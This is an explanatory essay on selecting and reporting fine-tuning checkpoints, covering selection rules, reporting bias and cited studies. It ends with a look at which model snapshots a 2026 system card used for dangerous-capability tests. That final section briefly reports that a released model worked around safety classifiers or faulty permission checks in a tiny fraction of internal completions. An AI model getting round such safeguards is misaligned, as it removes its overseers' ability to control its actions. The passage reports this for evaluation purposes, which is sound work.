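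The developer makes the main decisions before training. Models trained on short answers usually make most of their gains within about three epochs, so five should leave some room. With batches of 32, five epochs take 625 updates. The learning rate warms up and then decays to near zero by the last update. The program saves a checkpoint every half epoch, and because the developer uses LoRA, all ten checkpoints fit easily on a disk.

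The developer also writes down two rules. The first is to keep the final checkpoint unless an earlier one scores at least 3 points higher on the choosing set. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the questions, 3 points is three standard errors. If all ten checkpoints were equally good, at least one of the nine earlier ones would reach that lead only about 1% of the time. The second rule is that the model may lose no more than 10 points from the original model's 78% on a general instruction-following test with 500 prompts, because it must also follow other instructions.

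After training, the developer scores all ten checkpoints on the choosing set. The table shows the scores for the checkpoints saved at the end of each epoch. None of the other checkpoints scored higher than the one from epoch 4.

| Epoch | Choosing set | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 76% |
| 2 | 75.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 72% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 71% |

The checkpoint from epoch 4 scores highest, but it is only 0.8 points ahead of the final one. That is well within the noise, so the developer keeps the final checkpoint. It has lost 7 points on instruction-following, which the rule allows. If it had lost 15, the developer could have looked for an earlier checkpoint within the limit, or repeated the training with a schedule that ends after three epochs. The shorter run would have the advantage of completing its learning-rate decay.

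The developer then runs the final checkpoint once on the confirmation set, where it scores 76.4%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 2.6 points either way. The developer reports the 76.4% and doesn't try another checkpoint, even though this score is slightly lower than the first.

Suppose the run had ended with a sudden drop and the final checkpoint had scored 62.0% on the choosing set. The developer first repeats the test and reads some of the failed queries, in case the evaluation program has a fault. If the score is still low, the developer follows the rule and keeps the checkpoint from epoch 4, which is almost 16 points ahead. That checkpoint scores 76.8% on the confirmation set, about a point less than on the choosing set. A small fall is expected because its choosing-set score was the highest of several noisy scores. Its 72% on instruction-following is also within the limit,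 so the company can use it while the developer looks for the cause of the drop.

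## What should a report say about its checkpoints?

Suppose a paper reports that a fine-tuned agent completes 64% of its test tasks. A reader can't tell from that number alone whether the neighbouring checkpoints did about as well, how many checkpoints the researchers scored, or whether they used the test tasks to choose this one. If they scored a single checkpoint chosen in advance, 64% is a fair estimate of its success rate. If they scored eleven and reported the best, the figure is probably too high, and some of the other ten may have been much worse.

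### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose two fine-tuning methods have the following success rates on the same 200 tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Epoch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 66% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| Method B | 50% | 57% | 62% | 64% | 64% |

Method A is 10 points ahead at epoch 2, but method B is 3 points ahead at the end. If a paper reports each method's best test score, A is ahead again, by 66% to 64%. If the methods disagree on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so only the 10-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

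The HotpotQA search agents show a similar reversal. After one epoch, the agent trained on two demonstrations per question was 2.6 points ahead of the agent trained on one. After seven epochs it was 0.9 points behind, though that difference is within the noise. One-epoch comparisons are especially risky with long reasoning data, where most of the improvement comes later.

Reporting the best test score also favours whichever method had more checkpoints. Suppose two methods and all their checkpoints are equally good, and any two checkpoints from the same run disagree on 10% of 200 tasks. If one method has three checkpoints and the other has eleven, their best scores will be too high by about 1.3 and 2.5 points on average, so the second method will appear more than a point better.

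*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published scores on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, in which each agent learns from only two to three hours of play per game. The published scores put the algorithm CURL ahead of an older one, DER, but Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments strongly favoured DER. CURL's score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over evaluations, which makes it not comparable with results from the end of training. When they scored DER by the same procedure, it did far better than CURL's published result, and the change of procedure made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

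Published results for fine-tuned agents also vary widely. Ferraz and colleagues collected scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the official ALFWorld test. One earlier paper reports 80.7% for supervised fine-tuning combined with ReAct, a method in which the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. Their own plain LoRA fine-tuning reached 94.1%, also higher than the 85% of two more elaborate training methods. The papers may differ in many ways besides training length, so without details of the training and the choice of checkpoint, a reader can't tell whether the checkpoint explains the gap.

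Some differences are too large for the choice of checkpoint to matter much. Ferraz and colleagues compared their methods after a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld. For Ministral 3-8B, training with retrieved examples raised success on the hard tasks by 54.1 points over ordinary LoRA, with a 95% interval of 39.3 to 68.9. On ScienceWorld, the same method scored 14.1 points higher than a version that used retrieval only at test time, with an interval of 0.0 to 28.1. Choosing a different epoch could plausibly have changed the second conclusion, but probably not the first.

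### Proposals for better reporting

Ferraz and colleagues recommend reporting several checkpoints, which would show both late gains and sudden drops. But their main comparisons use one fixed training length per environment. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a checkpoint by its test score, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold at other lengths.

Chang and colleagues want papers to distinguish three claims: that a selection rule improves with more validation data, that it beats choosing by validation loss, and that it beats keeping the final checkpoint. In their experiments, choosing by generated answers clearly beat choosing by loss but did not clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint. They also want researchers to fix their choices before looking at the test results, as they themselves did in their commonsense experiment. They disclose that their mathematics analysis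 reused runs that were already complete.

Runs that share a model, task and training method tend to behave alike, so Chang and colleagues resampled whole groups of these runs to calculate their uncertainty intervals. Treating all 1,038 checkpoints as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

Other proposals concern how hard the researchers searched for a good result. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that the better of two methods can depend on how many settings the researchers try. On a sentiment-classification task, a simple linear model was the better choice with fewer than ten tries, while a neural network won with more. They therefore recommend reporting the expected best validation score for each number of tries $n$:

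$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $V$ is the score of one run, and $\hat P$ is the share of completed runs that satisfy the condition. The expression in brackets estimates the probability that the best of $n$ runs scores exactly $v$. If four runs score 70, 72, 74 and 80%, the formula gives 74% for one run and 76% for the better of two.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, averaging the higher score from each of the six pairs of different runs gives an unbiased estimate of 76.7%. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators, found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better,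 and suggested that low variance matters too.

The formula assumes that the scores are independent, but scores from checkpoints in a single run are not. It therefore suits scores from complete runs, with the rule for choosing a checkpoint treated as part of each run.

*Show Your Work* also offers a simple test of whether a comparison is fair. A method that wins with the smaller search can't owe its advantage to extra tries, but one that wins with the larger search might. The same reasoning applies to the number of checkpoints. Readers often lack the information to use this test. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 24% gave validation accuracy.

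Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals to show the variation between runs, even when there are only 3 to 10 runs, although they found that the intervals are too narrow with 3. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so varies less than the median. In fine-tuning, however, a collapsed run would be in the lowest quarter, which this mean leaves out. A paper that uses it should also give the number of collapsed runs or, as they also suggest, plot the share of runs that exceed each score.

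### A filled-in example

The table shows an invented experiment, loosely based on the 50-epoch ALFWorld runs. The agent has no retrieval, and selection and testing both use hard tasks from the ALFWorld training set that were previously unused.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA at rank 8 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Planned length | 50 epochs, fixed before training |
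| Runs | Four, with different seeds, all completed |
| Checkpoints saved | 50 per run, one after each epoch |
| Checkpoints scored | 11 per run: epoch 1 and every fifth epoch |
| Selection data | 300 hard tasks |
| Selection rule, fixed before training | Keep the final checkpoint unless an earlier one is at least 10 points better |
| Test data | 600 other hard tasks, first used after the selection |
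| Final checkpoints on the test | 52%, 49%, 54% and 21% (mean 44.0%) |
| Selected checkpoints on the test | 52%, 49%, 54% and 47% (mean 50.5%) |
| 95% interval for each score | 3 to 4 points either way |
| Collapsed runs | One of four, between epochs 45 and 50; a repeat test confirmed it |

An appendix would list the selection scores of all 44 checkpoints, so that readers could compare the method with others at any epoch.

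The mean of 44.0% estimates the score someone would get by training once and keeping the final checkpoint without testing it. It is very uncertain, with a 95% interval across runs of roughly 19 to 69%, because one of just four runs collapsed. For someone who follows the selection rule, the estimate is 50.5%, with an interval of about 46 to 55%. With so few runs, the individual scores are more informative than either interval.

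If the researchers had left out the collapsed run, the final checkpoints would have averaged 51.7%, and readers would not have known about the risk. Researchers can omit such a run without intending to mislead. Chang and colleagues, for example, included only runs with valid measurements for every checkpoint. That is sensible for their comparison, but a collapsed run may be more likely to have missing measurements. A paper with such a rule should therefore say how many runs it excluded and why.

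The seeds are worth listing, but reusing them doesn't guarantee the same result. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a set of 100 runs with the same seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because some GPU calculations vary between runs.

### What to do with a small budget

Scoring checkpoints can take a lot of computation. The invented experiment needs 13,200 episodes to score 44 checkpoints on 300 tasks each, and another 3,000 for the test. A small research group might reasonably prefer to use that computation for training.

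But researchers can fill in many of the table's entries without extra work, because they already know the schedule, the planned length, the number of checkpoints they scored and how they chose one. Dodge and colleagues stress that their 2019 proposal concerns reporting and doesn't require extra experiments.

The first priority is a good test of the final checkpoint on tasks that played no part in any decision. After that, if the paper claims that one *method* is better than another, a second training run is usually more informative than ten more checkpoints from the first, which all share the same seed. If the paper presents a single *model*, other runs matter less, and it is more useful to check that the final checkpoint isn't unusual.

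For a single model, the group could score three checkpoints on the same 300 selection tasks: the final one, the one just before it, and one from halfway through. A large gap between the last two would reveal a sudden drop, and the halfway score would show whether the model had improved much since then. Adding 600 test episodes would bring the total to 1,500, less than a tenth of the larger design.

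The group can also publish its checkpoints so that others can test them. With the LoRA settings Ferraz and colleagues used, a checkpoint for Llama-3.1-8B contains about 6.8 million trained parameters, which take up roughly 14 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Eleven checkpoints take up about 150 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for one copy of the full model.

### Which snapshot did the safety tests use?

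Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. If the model's behaviour can change between neighbouring checkpoints, a test of an earlier checkpoint is weaker evidence about the released one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, reports results from the final checkpoints, or "snapshots", unless a section states otherwise. To assess catastrophic risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

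For chemical and biological risks, some results come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards.

| Tests | Snapshot |
|---|---|
| Tests in which experts and other people worked with the model | Generally the earlier helpful-only one |
| Automated tests related to known biological weapons | The earlier helpful-only one for several scores |
| Automated tests related to novel biological weapons | The final one |

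According to the summary of the risk findings, "all the evaluations in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which is hard to reconcile with this list. "This section" may mean only the summary, but a reader could easily take it to include the detailed results that follow.

Anthropic had a good reason to use a helpful-only version, since refusals can hide a model's ability to carry out dangerous requests. But the tested snapshot came from earlier in training than the released model and lacked its safeguards, and either difference could affect the results.

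The biology experts gave the helpful-only snapshot a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses the experts saw, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model could be somewhat more capable than the ratings suggest. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as "representative", but in its account of these tests it doesn't say how much earlier the snapshot was or how it checked that the snapshot was representative.

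A developer could support such a claim by running identical automated tests on both snapshots and publishing the scores side by side. The tests must be identical because changing a test can change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated a multiple-choice virology test, and two older models switched order. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but changing a test between snapshots could hide a real difference or create a false one.

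Two checkpoints can have similar average scores and still differ in rare behaviour. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, among other problems, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a developer would need to examine about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Testing two checkpoints on a few hundred prompts would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether they differ in how often they do this.

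The weight an earlier test deserves also depends on what it measures. Knowledge of virology probably changes little late in training, unless the developer adds new material on the subject. Refusals can change much more. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics. The clearest examples of sudden changes come from small models, so they don't show that large jumps are common in a model like Mythos 5.1. Still, a developer who can repeat only some of the tests on the final snapshot should start with refusals and other behaviour that the last stage of training was meant to change.
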